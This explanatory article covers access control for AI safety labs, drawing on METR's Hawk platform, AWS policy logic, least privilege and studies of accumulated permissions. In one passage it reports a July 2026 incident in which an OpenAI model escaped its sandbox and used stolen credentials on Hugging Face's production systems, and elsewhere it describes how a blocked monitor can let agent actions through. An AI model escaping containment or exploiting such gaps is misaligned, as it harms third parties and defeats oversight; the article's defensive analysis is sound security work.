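# Access control in AI safety labs: least privilege, bootstrap administrators and accumulated permissions

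## Identities, permissions and what an AI safety lab has to protect

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may do what on a computer system. It is important to AI safety labs, the organisations (and teams inside AI companies) that test AI models or research their safety. Such a lab usually rents machines and storage from a cloud provider and uses them to run evaluations, which are tests where software records what a model does as it attempts tasks. People, programs and AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) all need some access to these systems. They tend to keep that access after they stop needing it, for example when a project ends or a colleague changes teams. A lab can limit this by using full administrative rights only during the short period when it sets up a system, doing daily work with narrower rights, and removing rights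 that the work no longer needs.

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether cutting-edge AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, publishes the code and manual for Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on Amazon Web Services (AWS). METR built Hawk on Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and METR's *Inspect Hawk* recommends Hawk to teams that run evaluations regularly and at volume. Hawk is a useful example because METR is unusually frank in the manual about the platform's gaps.

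### One evaluation, from sign-in to results

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model solves basic Python problems. The minimal example in METR's *Running Evaluations* is a short file that specifies a package of tasks, one task from it, a model and a maximum number of samples. The researcher signs in and submits the file with one command.

When the researcher signs in, the lab's identity provider (the service that keeps the list of staff and their groups) checks who they are and issues a token, a signed piece of text sent with every later request. The researcher is an *identity*, meaning anything a system can recognise and grant permissions to. Programs, runs and AI agents can also be identities. The token is a *credential*, meaning a key, token or password that proves an identity to a system. Hawk's tokens also list the researcher's groups, and each group grants permissions. A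 *permission* is the right to perform one action on one resource or set of resources, such as calling a particular model or reading a particular run's logs.

The file goes to the API server, the service that starts runs. A *run* is one execution of an evaluation or experiment. The server validates the token and the file, checks that the researcher may use the models listed in the file, and creates a separate compartment for the run on the lab's machines. It then starts the *runner*, the program that executes the run, inside that compartment. The runner installs the packages, loads the task's code and sends the model its prompts.

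The runner needs permissions in the cloud account to write its logs. It gets them through a *role*, a named set of permissions that an identity can take on, usually for a limited time. METR's *Architecture* describes a token broker that exchanges proof of identity for short-lived credentials and gives the runner access only to the storage folder of its own run.

The runner sends the tested agent's commands to a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the runner, to be executed. Network rules block the sandbox from reaching the lab's internal network and the cloud address where programs can often get credentials. Internet access is off unless the task requires it. The task's code, which researchers write or download, executes in the runner, where these restrictions don't apply.

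Hawk sends model calls through a proxy named Middleman, which holds the keys that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers issue to the lab. According to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)*, the proxy authenticates the runner's request, checks the model's access group and forwards the call with the provider's key. The runner therefore does not need a copy of that key, although researchers can bypass the proxy by supplying their own. The proxy gives the same response to requests for forbidden models and nonexistent ones, so nobody can discover the names of secret models by guessing. Proxy administrators manage the keys, but can have them sent only to hosts that the platform's deployment settings permit.

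The runner writes its logs to S3, Amazon's file storage, and another program copies them into a database that the lab can search across runs. When a colleague opens a transcript (the full record of the model's messages and actions), the API server checks that colleague's groups before returning anything. METR advises operators not to give users direct access to the underlying storage, because reading the files directly would bypass this check.

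### How a cloud system decides a request

Each of these steps depends on a *policy*, a set of written rules that allow or deny actions. Each statement in an AWS policy allows or denies specified actions, usually on specified resources and sometimes only under a certain condition. One of Amazon's examples lets a user read the files in a confidential storage bucket only after signing in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

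According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, the cloud authenticates the identity making a request, determines which policies apply, and then evaluates them. Requests are refused by default (AWS, 2025). A request succeeds only if the applicable policies allow it, and a single matching deny overrides any allow. The root user, which comes with each new account and has full access to it, is exempt from the default refusal.

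A researcher's policy might allow reading everything in the results bucket, while the lab has added a deny rule on the folder for an unreleased model. The researcher can read every folder except that one, because the deny rule overrides the general grant. The researcher cannot delete files anywhere in the bucket, because no policy allows deletion.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea of refusing access by default to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. They argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to grant a needed permission, a legitimate user is refused and complains, but if someone forgets to exclude an intruder, the system keeps working and the mistake may stay hidden. Overly broad permissions can go unnoticed for the same reason, since they cause no trouble in normal use.

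A lab can attach policies in several places. AWS supports nine policy types, and the main ones for an evaluation platform appear below with examples from Hawk.

| Where the policy attaches | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An identity: a user, group or role | Grants or denies permissions | The proxy's role may call only the Amazon-hosted models that the operator lists |
| A resource, such as a storage bucket or a stored secret | Grants or denies access to that resource | Only the token broker and named emergency identities may read the key to the lab's private code |
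| A role, as its trust policy | Determines who may take on the role | An automated workflow in a private task repository may take on a publishing role |
| A user or role, as its permissions boundary | Caps what the identity's own policies can grant | An operator can set a boundary on the roles that Hawk creates |
| A whole account or organisation | Caps every identity or resource inside it | METR forbids anyone to stream the database's access log elsewhere |
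| A single session | Caps one set of temporary credentials | A runner's credentials reach only its own run's folder |

An identity can perform an action if at least one of its own policies grants it, every applicable cap permits it, and no policy denies it. Adding a cap never lets the identity do more. Policies attached to resources can also grant access. Within one account, such a grant is usually enough without one from the identity's own policies, and some of these grants are also exempt from the caps. Reading a person's own policies therefore gives an incomplete list of what that person can do.

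AWS's access rule is also only one of the checks on who can read a transcript. When the API server fetches one, AWS checks the server's role, not Hawk's model groups. The server's own code checks whether the individual reader has access. According to METR's *Security*, once an operator turns on an optional feature that lets people reread their stored exchanges with models, anything that can act as the API server's role can read every user's stored exchanges. Limiting each researcher's rights gives little protection if an attacker gains control of a program that has broad rights and handles their requests.

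### Least privilege and its neighbours

The principle of least privilege, from the same 1975 paper, addresses this. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among powerful programs and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. An *excess permission*, one that an identity holds but does not need for its current work, departs from the principle.

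Modern guidance often describes least privilege in terms of staff. *Principle of least privilege*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes it as giving people only the access they need to do their job, though its reviews also cover system and service accounts. The 1975 wording suits an AI safety lab better because it applies equally to programs and people. In the evaluation above, the researcher made one request and programs made nearly all the others.

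Least privilege means giving each user only the permissions their work requires. It is easy to confuse with authentication, which establishes who is making a request. A lab can authenticate everyone correctly and still let an intern delete the results database.

Sandboxing restricts what a piece of code can reach from the place where it executes. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* treats it as necessary wherever an evaluation runs untrusted or model-generated code. METR's *Hardening High-Risk Evals* warns that a sandbox's network rules do not govern tools that a model's provider runs on its own machines, such as web search, and advises leaving these tools off in high-risk tests. An operator can also have Hawk deny certain runs permission to use them, and the proxy then rejects the requests.

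Separation of duties requires two parties to carry out a sensitive action. Saltzer and Schroeder list a version of it as a separate principle and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys. Least privilege cannot replace it, because an employee whose job includes erasing old runs needs permission to erase them and could use that permission to destroy evidence. Requiring a second person's approval guards against this.

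### What the lab protects, and from what

Some of the most sensitive information a lab holds belongs to other companies. AI developers may let a lab test a model before release, and the model's abilities, or even its name, may be secret. Hawk keeps a model's real name separate from the public name that users see. Provider keys are also sensitive, because anyone who copies one can spend the lab's money and call every model the key gives access to.

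Private test material loses its value once it leaks. If a task and its solution end up in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model remembers the answer. Hawk therefore assigns restricted code to access groups separate from those for models. Transcripts can also expose the tasks and reasoning that developers choose not to publish. Hawk withholds stored exchanges with models known to return such reasoning.

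Results need protection against alteration as much as against disclosure. Hawk's administrators can edit scores, invalidate samples and delete other people's runs, all of which have legitimate uses. But a wrong score could lead a developer to release a model that should have stayed in testing. Saltzer and Schroeder divide security violations into unauthorised release, modification and denial of use. These categories fit what a lab has to protect well, since deleting results harms the lab even if nobody has read them. A lab inside an AI company may also have access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which need their own protections.

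The most familiar danger is a stolen credential. Hawk can issue a temporary link to let someone download a log, and METR notes that anyone who has the link can use it until it expires, usually after 15 minutes and otherwise after an hour. A stolen permanent key would work until someone noticed the theft and revoked it.

A configuration mistake can give users too much access even without an attacker. Hawk assigns a default set of groups to users whose tokens carry no recognised permission. If an operator put an administrators' group in that set, every such user would become an administrator. METR anticipated this error, so the API server does not start if it detects an administrators' group in the default set.

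Malicious insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are genuine. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared computer system was that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

Evaluation platforms run code that can act with someone else's permissions, a danger that ordinary offices face less often. In one of Hawk's two credential modes, the runner receives the access token of the person who launched the run. METR warns that task code can then do whatever that person can do. If an administrator launched the run, the code can resume other people's runs and make destructive edits to their samples. With any user's token, it can read the record of every model request that user has made with a token, including requests from unrelated work. METR recommends that administrators keep a separate identity for everyday use, and NCSC New Zealand gives organisations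 in general the same advice.

Code can cause harm without being malicious, and the actor may be the model under test. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during a test of its cybersecurity skills. With no human directing it, the model used stolen credentials to run code on the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Cloud Security Alliance, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem*, 2026).

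Least privilege reduces what the identity involved in a theft, mistake or betrayal can reach, but it does not prevent the incident itself.

### Why a lab's needs are hard to predict

To apply least privilege, an administrator has to know what each job involves. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent makes and cancels bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for certain flights. Those duties stay the same for years, so the administrator can write them down once. A safety researcher, though, may spend two weeks testing whether a model can find software flaws and the next two having another model grade essays, and each task needs different code, models and data.

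Even for a single run, it is hard to specify in advance what access is needed. METR asks researchers to declare every model that an evaluation may call, including graders that score answers, monitors that watch the agent and any fallbacks. But a grader can be set in a task's defaults, where it is easy to miss, and Hawk cannot detect such dependencies automatically. A researcher who reuses a colleague's task may not learn of the extra model until the proxy refuses a call to it.

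The same file submitted to Hawk on different days can also run different programs with the same permissions. This can happen when a researcher tells Hawk to install a package from a branch, a line of development that its maintainers keep changing. Hawk identifies such packages at submission and launches the run with a warning, unless the operator has chosen to refuse them. METR acknowledges that the check misses other packages that a declared package pulls in, and anything the task's code downloads while it runs.

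When an organisation is unsure which permissions an account needs, NCSC New Zealand advises granting fewer, testing, and adding more when something fails. This is sound advice for most office software, where a refusal delays someone by a few minutes. In an evaluation, a refusal can interrupt a long run or cause a failure that is harder to notice. One of METR's monitoring programs uses a model to score an agent's proposed actions before they go ahead. If the proxy blocks the monitor's call to that model, the monitor cannot score the action and passes it to the next approver in the chain. A human approver holds the action for review, but an automatic approver set to approve lets it through. Because a missing permission can disable a safety check in this way, researchers have a legitimate reason to ask for more access than they are sure they need.

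## Why permissions accumulate, and how large the excess is

When a researcher lacks a necessary permission, something usually stops working and the researcher asks an administrator for access. Excess permissions don't interrupt work in this way, and hardly anyone asks for less access. Administrators therefore hear about most shortages and almost no excesses, so nearly all their corrections add permissions.

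The same imbalance affects how much access people grant to begin with. CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, guidance from New Zealand's computer emergency response team, gives the example of a system account that might only need to view data. Granting it administrative access is easier, because that covers whatever the account turns out to need. CERT NZ advises against this unless someone can name an action that requires it, and asks organisations to record the justification for later reviews. According to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*, software suppliers also often request every permission their services might ever use, so that they don't have to ask again.

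Each of these decisions can be sensible for the person who makes it, especially in a lab where a refusal may ruin a long run. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) warn in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that individually reasonable grants of access can add up to far more than the work requires.

### Grants that outlive the work

The simplest cause is that people keep the access they got for a project after they finish it. Nath, Soneji and colleagues (2025), in *It's almost like Frankenstein*, interviewed 14 researchers and 10 administrators about the shared computing systems of 11 universities and a national laboratory. These systems are much like an AI safety lab's platform, since small teams share expensive machines and large datasets, and team members change often.

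"It's easy to remember to add people to access controls," one administrator said in an interview, but getting anyone to remember removals was really hard. One researcher admitted that the head of the team sometimes forgot. Others described former members who could still use the machines, in some cases until the university closed their email accounts. A team leader could have written to the computing centre to end someone's access, but had to remember to do it. Interviews with 24 people can't establish how common this is, but they show how it happens in well-run teams where everyone trusts each other.

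Programs tend to keep their access even longer than people do. When an employee leaves, the personnel department records the last day. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* points out that a program's identity has no such date and gradually falls out of use. Someone may also have written its credential into other code, so deleting the identity can break something unexpected. A lab may build a scoring program for one model release and, a year later, be unsure whether it can safely remove the program's role.

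To see how quickly unneeded permissions build up, suppose a researcher receives six new permissions a month and needs each one for two months. From the second month onwards, the researcher needs 12 permissions. The table compares the number the researcher holds at the end of a month if nobody removes any with the number if each permission expires after three months.

| Month | Permissions needed | Held without removal | Share needed | Held with three-month expiry | Share needed |
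|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 12 | 100% |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 67% | 18 | 67% |
| 6 | 12 | 36 | 33% | 18 | 67% |
| 12 | 12 | 72 | 17% | 18 | 67% |
| 24 | 12 | 144 | 8% | 18 | 67% |

After two years without removal, the researcher has 132 excess permissions. With expiry there are six.

The share of a researcher's permissions that are still needed does not depend on how many are granted. Suppose a researcher receives *r* permissions a month and needs each for *n* months. If none are removed, after *t* months the researcher holds *r × t* and needs *r × n*, so the needed share is *n / t*, which falls every month. A researcher who changes tasks half as often, and so receives three permissions a month instead of six, holds 72 after two years and needs six, which is again 8%. If grants expire after *e* months, the share settles at *n / e*.

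If a task takes four months instead of two, a three-month grant expires while the researcher still needs it, and the work stops. This is inconvenient, but the researcher will usually notice and can ask for a renewal, whereas nobody would have noticed a permission that lasted too long. Some permissions can expire without causing an obvious failure, such as a monitor's access to the model that scores an agent's actions, so a lab would want to renew these before a long run starts.

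### Copied roles and ready-made policies

When someone joins a team, the quickest way to set up their access is to copy a colleague's. In the model, a newcomer given a copy of the two-year researcher's permissions starts with 144 and needs at most 12. If the newcomer loses none over the next two years, the total reaches 288, of which about 4% are useful. The administrator can't easily leave out the old permissions when copying, because the list doesn't show which project each one was for unless somebody wrote that down.

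Group permissions can also give people more access than they need. Seven of the ten administrators whom Nath and colleagues interviewed grouped users by the professor they worked for and gave each group shared access. One researcher in such a system needed a single folder from each simulation and worried about having access to the other 63 directories, where a mistake could delete everything. When that researcher's team wanted to share some datasets with a temporary collaborator, the administrators told them to copy the data into a separate directory. The team then realised that the collaborator could also open every other directory in their folder, a problem they had not solved.

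Cloud providers also publish ready-made policies for common tasks so that developers don't have to write their own. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), a study of permissions in cloud applications, notes that these policies often grant more than an application requires. The provider can also change them later. In December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read the contents of stored files to the policy for its support service. AWS had intended the service to see only metadata. Customers had not decided to grant this access, and checking the policy in November would have given them no reason to expect it.

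Some permissions come to cover more as an organisation adds new resources. Hawk can fetch private code through a GitHub App, an identity that gives a program access to code hosted on GitHub. METR's *New Environment Setup* warns that an App installed on all of an organisation's repositories (separate stores of code) also covers any created later. A lab that creates a repository for secret test tasks would then expose it to the App without changing any permission. METR recommends selecting repositories individually, because everyone who can launch a run can read every private repository the App covers, except where a separate rule restricts the code.

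### How one missing tool made a stronger role the default

An organisation that writes its own roles can still have these problems. *Maintain a read-only IAM role* (2026), a design decision record published by the infrastructure team for GOV.UK, the British government's website, describes one such failure.

Before May 2025, the team had four roles for engineers who worked on its AWS accounts and application clusters: ReadOnly, User, PowerUser and Admin. It wanted engineers to do routine work with limited permissions, and it controlled access to the more dangerous permissions more tightly. It then surveyed its developers and found that most of them began every session as PowerUser, which gave them more permissions than they needed. ReadOnly did not include Amazon Athena, a tool for searching data in S3, so developers using ReadOnly had to switch roles whenever a task called for Athena, and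 most had grown tired of doing so.

Because the weak role allowed too little, people ended up with more access than they would have had if it had allowed slightly more. The same could easily happen in an AI safety lab. If a role lets researchers open transcripts but not search across them, they will probably work in whichever role allows both, even if that role also lets them delete runs.

The GOV.UK team replaced the ReadOnly, User and PowerUser roles with one called Developer, whose permissions were closer to what developers needed. This solved the original problem, but Developer was now the weakest role available. It could update and delete the settings that keep applications running, because developers' work includes doing so. As a result, someone who only wanted to look around could take a live application offline.

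In June 2025 the team decided to bring ReadOnly back for developers who only want to look at something, apprentices and other junior staff, and outsiders such as security testers. The team thought the role should give no more access than reading the source code would, so it blocked the role from reading stored secrets or the files in S3. This makes the new ReadOnly quite strict, but developers no longer have to do their main work in it. The team also planned to let engineers switch to it in the same way as any other role, so choosing it would take no extra effort.

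The team thought another role was worth the small amount of work needed to maintain it. The record includes no second survey, so it is unclear how often developers choose ReadOnly when it would be enough.

### Identities that do several jobs

When several jobs share one identity, that identity needs the permissions of all of them, so each job runs with permissions that only the others use. Yeboah-Duako and Datta illustrate this with a task-management application made of five small programs that use one database table. The developer wrote a single policy with six permissions and applied it to all five programs, though each program needed only one permission. The program that lists tasks needed to read the table, but it could also delete entries from it. An attacker who found a flaw in that program could have erased everyone's tasks.

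Five separate policies would have removed five sixths of the permissions, but the developer would have had to write and maintain all five. Most developers avoid that effort. Of the 789 applications in the study, 699 used only a shared policy for all their programs, and 52 used only separate ones.

Many teams use automated workflows on GitHub to do things like test new code whenever someone submits it, or publish a package. A workflow is made up of jobs, and each job is made up of steps, many of which use components written by strangers. GitHub lets developers set permissions for a job but not for a step, so every step gets all the permissions given to the job. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) studied 42 jobs with excess permissions and found that on average six steps in each could change something in the repository, while one needed to. In March 2025 an attacker took over a popular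 component that lists changed files and made it print credentials to the workflows' logs, which affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

People also share accounts. One researcher told Nath and colleagues that five members of a team used one account and competed for computing time. A shared account's records don't show who did what, so an administrator who wants to reduce its permissions can't tell who still needs which ones.

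### Secrets shared between environments

Software teams usually maintain several copies of a platform, called environments. Production does the real work. Teams test changes in staging, which closely resembles production, before releasing them, and individual engineers try things out in development environments. Every environment needs credentials for outside services, which are tedious to set up by hand. To save engineers this work on Hawk, METR has development environments use staging's secrets automatically.

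One of these secrets is the private key of the GitHub App that Hawk uses to fetch code. Anyone with the key can act as the App and read the repositories it covers. METR therefore restricts staging's key to the token broker, which gives runners their short-lived credentials, and to any emergency identities the operator lists.

But every development environment has its own token broker that also needs the key, so staging's policy accepts any broker role whose name fits a pattern beginning with "dev-". An engineer who deploys a development environment creates a role with a matching name and can influence the code that uses it, and that code can fetch the key. METR acknowledges that anyone who can deploy a development environment can read staging's key, regardless of which emergency identities the operator has listed.

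These engineers can get the key because METR both shares staging's secrets and lets engineers create their own environments. Each choice is convenient, but nobody decided that together they should give these engineers access to the key. An administrator who checked only the list of emergency identities would not discover that they can get it.

METR keeps the arrangement and limits the damage by telling operators to create a separate App for each environment and to install staging's App on only a few test repositories. Someone who steals the staging key then can't use it to access production's code. This protection depends on operators following the advice. If an operator installed staging's App on the lab's private task repository, every engineer with a development environment could read the tasks.

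### Measurements of people and programs

The best-known figure on excess permissions comes from Microsoft (2023), which announced that identities, meaning people or programs, were using only 1% of the permissions they had. The *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* draws on more than 500 risk assessments that covered AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. More than 60% of identities had used none of their permissions for 90 days. More than half were what Microsoft calls super admins, with access to every permission and every resource.

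These two groups explain much of the result. The cloud platforms offered over 40,000 permissions, so an administrator who had all of them and regularly used 400 would be using 1%. The inactive identities used none of theirs, which lowered the average. Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated that average, but if it gave every identity equal weight and exactly 60% were inactive, the rest would have used about 2.5% of their permissions on average. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in a dramatic number, because the report advertises its product for finding unused permissions.

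Figures from other years and companies differ somewhat, but they all show that most permissions go unused. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. For 2023, Microsoft reported that 2% of permissions were in use, based on 209 million identities. The share of program identities that were inactive had fallen from 80% to 40% within a year, which Microsoft credited partly to its own product. The security company Permiso, cited by Dark Reading, found that 5.3% of permissions were in use across all users and roles in 2022. That is about five times as high as the figure Microsoft published a few months later, so the method evidently makes a large difference.

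Yeboah-Duako and Datta collected open-source applications for AWS in October 2025 and compared what each program's code does with what its policy allows, a method that doesn't depend on records of use. Their tool searches the code for requests to cloud services, looks up the permission each request needs, and subtracts those permissions from the ones in the policy. They analysed 789 applications made up of 1,293 programs.

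Of the applications studied, 47.7% had excess permissions. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. In total, the developers had granted 538,390 permissions where 1,896 would have been enough, so 99.65% were unnecessary.

That last percentage is a poor guide to a typical application, however, because it comes mostly from 184 applications whose policies used wildcards, patterns such as "s3:\*" that grant every action in a service at once. These applications averaged 2,878 permissions each and accounted for about 98% of the total. The other 605 averaged fewer than 15, and the tool would have removed about 62% of those permissions. A lab that stops using wildcards for actions would thus eliminate most of its excess permissions but still have many left.

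Reading a program's code can reveal rare requests that watching it run would miss, but it can overlook requests made through third-party libraries. To check their results, Yeboah-Duako and Datta deployed applications with the reduced policies and tested 31 programs. Of these, 29 behaved as before on software that imitates AWS, and 21 did on AWS itself, where deployment problems prevented nearly all the other tests. The one real failure they found came from a library call that the tool had overlooked. The study covers public projects built with one popular framework, and a lab's private code could be better or worse.

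### Measurements of automated workflows

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 99.8% of 447,238 workflows, drawn from 213,854 repositories, had more permissions than they should. The study checked whether each workflow's file had a field restricting its permissions, but did not observe which permissions the workflows used. Only 900 workflows had the field. Without it, a workflow received GitHub's default permissions at the time, which included the right to change the repository's code.

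So the figure measures how many developers had accepted the default, which was nearly all of them. Some of their workflows needed to make changes. The sample probably contains unusually many of these, since Koishybayev and colleagues found the repositories by searching for events that workflows had caused between 2019 and July 2021. They argue that automated testing and publishing should not normally need to change code. That is a reasonable general rule, but it doesn't show that any particular workflow had too much access.

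Later work suggests that developers have become more careful. In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin compared two versions of the same 18,938 workflows from popular, active projects. The share that specified no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024, though only 9.5% then set permissions separately for each job, as GitHub recommends. A missing permissions field is also weaker evidence of excess access than it used to seem, because a repository's owner can restrict the default permissions in its settings, which don't appear in the workflow files.

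Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows in the most popular repositories and classed 46.3% as having excess permissions. This study and the one that reported 99.8% used different samples and definitions, so the two figures don't show a decline. Parkinson and colleagues still cited the 99.8% in 2026, alongside Microsoft's 1%, as evidence that organisations rarely achieve least privilege. That conclusion is sound, but a lab shouldn't expect its own accounts to match either figure.

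### What a count of unused permissions can and cannot show

Counting excess permissions gives each one equal weight, though many are harmless. Moazen and colleagues ran 39 jobs and recorded which permissions each step used. By their strict definition, a job has excess permissions if any of its steps doesn't use all of the job's permissions, and 38 of the 39 jobs met it. When they excluded permissions to read things that are already public, the number fell to 14. In the other 24 jobs, the excess permissions would only let an attacker read what anyone can read. But in a private repository that contains unpublished test tasks, the same permissions could reveal the tasks to a malicious component.

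Other permissions go unused because they are rarely needed. Microsoft calls an identity inactive after 90 days without activity. An identity that restores the results database from a backup might go unused for years, but the lab would badly need it if the database failed. Removing it would reduce the lab's count of inactive identities but make it harder to recover from such a failure.

A count of excess permissions can also hide a serious danger. A program might use 99 of its 100 permissions, while the unused one allows it to rewrite its own policy. Only 1% of its permissions would be excess, but anyone who took over the program could use that one to obtain all the others in the account. This is *privilege escalation*, using the permissions one holds to gain permissions one was not given. A program with 40 unused permissions to list the names of storage folders is much less of a worry. Yeboah-Duako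 and Datta found that 93 applications had permissions that can help an attacker escalate, and only 19 needed them. Developers had also given 12 applications permissions for actions such as switching off logs or deleting alarms, which none of the 12 needed.

Moazen and colleagues graded 83 excess permissions in 42 jobs by the harm they could do. They rated 59% as high or critical, a group that includes the right to change code, and about 40% as low. A lab can't tell from the total alone which permissions to deal with first.

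Most counts also ignore how many resources an action applies to. A program that only has permission to read files, and does so every day, may appear to have no excess even though the permission covers every file in the account and the program reads only one folder. In the sample that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied, 354 of the 789 applications had a policy that applied at least one action to all resources. They attribute the scale of the data breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 700 storage buckets, to this pattern.

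Indirect access is even harder to count. A list of a Hawk engineer's permissions would include the right to deploy a development environment but not the right to read staging's GitHub key, even though the engineer can obtain the key by deploying one. A count based on use can also miss permissions that an identity uses but doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues note that AI agents often choose a tool with more power than the task requires. The stronger permission would then be in regular use, and a review that looked only for unused permissions would leave it in place.

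## The bootstrap administrator: full power for setup only

Permissions usually build up slowly, but a new standalone AWS account starts with a single identity, the root user, that holds all of them. Administrators decide who can sign in and what each identity may do, so someone with broad permissions has to act before any limited role exists. Permission to create roles is close to full power, because anyone who can create a role and choose its policy can create an administrator role and then use it.

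A lab therefore can't apply least privilege to the first step, but it can decide how long the exception lasts. The *bootstrap administrator* is the identity with full power that sets up an empty account and creates narrower roles for later use. The most important of these is the *deployment role*, which creates and updates the platform's infrastructure. Once that role works, the lab can withdraw the administrator's credentials. If it doesn't, whoever set up the platform will probably keep using them for updates, since they work for everything.

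### The setup, in order

The lab begins by securing the root login with a strong password and a second factor. AWS's *Authorization and Authentication* treats an authenticator app on a phone as unsuitable for emergency logins, partly because the phone may be out of charge. A hardware key such as a Yubikey avoids that problem and can protect several accounts. The lab then locks the key away and stops using root, but it must still keep track of the login because root keeps powers that most other identities lack. In Hawk, for example, only root and the emergency identities that an operator has listed can delete the protected repositories of task images, according to METR's *Managing Your Deployment*.

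Next, the administrator connects the account to the lab's identity provider, so that people sign in under their own names and get sessions that expire. An administrator must also configure some related settings once per account. For example, Hawk's optional program for copying staff and group lists from Okta, a commercial identity provider, needs an AWS feature that lets programs prove their identity to other services. Hawk's deployment requires this feature to be on already, so METR tells operators to enable it first.

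The lab should start logging before it creates any more roles, so that if investigators later find a role nobody recognises, they can see who created it. AWS CloudTrail records requests to the account, but Hawk does not set up a lasting CloudTrail record. METR gets its own from AWS Control Tower, a service for governing many accounts, and other operators have to arrange one separately. AWS advises setting up such controls during the bootstrap and making sure that developers' identities can't bypass them. A lab can do this by storing the logs in a different account that the deployment role can't access.

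Hawk uses Pulumi, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from code and keeps a record of everything it has built, called the *infrastructure state*. Pulumi needs somewhere to keep this record before it builds anything, so the administrator next creates a storage bucket by hand, along with a key that encrypts the secret settings. The deployment role will need to read and write the record and use the key, but it doesn't need to delete either. METR's *Deploying Hawk on AWS* warns that if Pulumi fails to connect to the new bucket, it stays connected to the previous one, which on a shared machine may belong to another organisation. METR tells operators to check the address before they run anything else.

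The administrator can now create the permissions boundary, and then the deployment role it limits. AWS expects the administrator responsible for the account's security to write the boundary, since developers shouldn't set their own limits.

The deployment role then needs a test that goes beyond one successful deployment. AWS points out that reversing a failed deployment requires permission to delete things. Without it, a failed deployment can leave the infrastructure half changed, and someone has to repair it by hand. For Hawk, a thorough test would deploy a trial environment, change a setting, deploy again and tear everything down. METR supplies tests for the middle of this process that submit real evaluations to real models and check that the results arrive. A first deployment takes 30 to 45 minutes and a teardown well over an hour, so the full test would take an afternoon. The lab should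 also use the role to attempt something forbidden, such as switching off the logs, and confirm that the attempt fails.

Withdrawal comes last and takes several actions:

- delete any access keys made for the setup, including copies on people's machines
- remove the administrator from the group that grants full power
- revoke open sessions, since temporary credentials can keep working after someone leaves a group
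- make a harmless request with the old credentials and check that AWS refuses it
- list every identity in the account and find out what each one is for

The list matters because someone with full power can create a second administrator within a minute, either deliberately or by forgetting to delete a test role. The lab will still need a closely logged way to regain full power in emergencies.

Labs do lose credentials. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole an API key for public models in March 2026, though it believes they accessed no sensitive information. With a permanent administrator's key to a cloud account, they could have read the results stored there and created their own identities.

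### The roles that AWS's bootstrap command creates

The `cdk bootstrap` command in AWS's Cloud Development Kit (CDK) carries out part of this sequence. CDK lets developers describe infrastructure in an ordinary programming language. It turns their code into a template, which the AWS service CloudFormation uses to create the resources. Before anyone can deploy this way, an administrator has to run the bootstrap command, which creates a storage bucket, a repository for container images and the five roles below, as described by AWS.

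| Role | Used by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy role | CDK's command-line tool or an automated pipeline | Starts deployments |
| Execution role | CloudFormation | Creates, changes and deletes the resources in the template |
| File publishing role | CDK's tool or a build service | Writes files to the storage bucket |
| Image publishing role | CDK's tool or a build service | Writes images to the repository |
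| Lookup role | CDK's tool | Reads information about what the account already contains |

The publishing roles are carefully limited to their part of the work, but the execution role is not. By default, it has no permissions boundary and has AWS's AdministratorAccess policy, which allows every action on every resource.

Suppose a lab lets an engineer start deployments but do little else in the account. The engineer writes and deploys a template that creates a role with full access and lets the engineer take it on. CloudFormation creates the role using the execution role's permissions, which makes the engineer an administrator. AWS acknowledges this in its notes on the bootstrap template. Version 7 removed the deploy role's permission to read storage buckets directly, but AWS says the role is "effectively an administrator" and could use CloudFormation to make a bucket readable anyway.

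A lab can delete the bootstrap administrator's keys and still leave the same power in daily use through a deploy role. A review of who holds administrator rights might find no people, even though everyone who can take on the deploy role can get those rights indirectly.

Developers can mistakenly think they have avoided this by using separate logins for setup and deployment. Gary, a developer on AWS's question-and-answer forum, bootstrapped an environment with an administrator profile, deployed with a development profile and asked whether this was right. Another user replied that it seemed fine. Separating the logins was sensible, but unless someone had also changed the execution role's default policy, CloudFormation was still deploying with full administrator rights.

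A boundary in the wrong place causes the same problem. According to the answer in a forum thread titled *iam permission boundary does not prevent cdk escalating privilege access*, CDK passes a separate execution role to CloudFormation, and that role determines what a deployment can do. A boundary only on the person who runs the command does not restrict what CloudFormation does afterwards, so the boundary has to be on the execution role.

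When AWS introduced this design, some teams lost a setup that had worked for them. CDK's first version could deploy with the current user's own permissions, so a team could give each project's pipeline a narrow role. In *(bootstrap): Least privilege deployments with CDK V2*, a GitHub discussion, a developer moving to the second version asked why the main way of using it gave full account access to anyone who could assume one role. Another participant described pipelines whose roles covered only the services each project used. Changing back was awkward because existing deployments kept using the new execution role even after a team changed CDK's settings.

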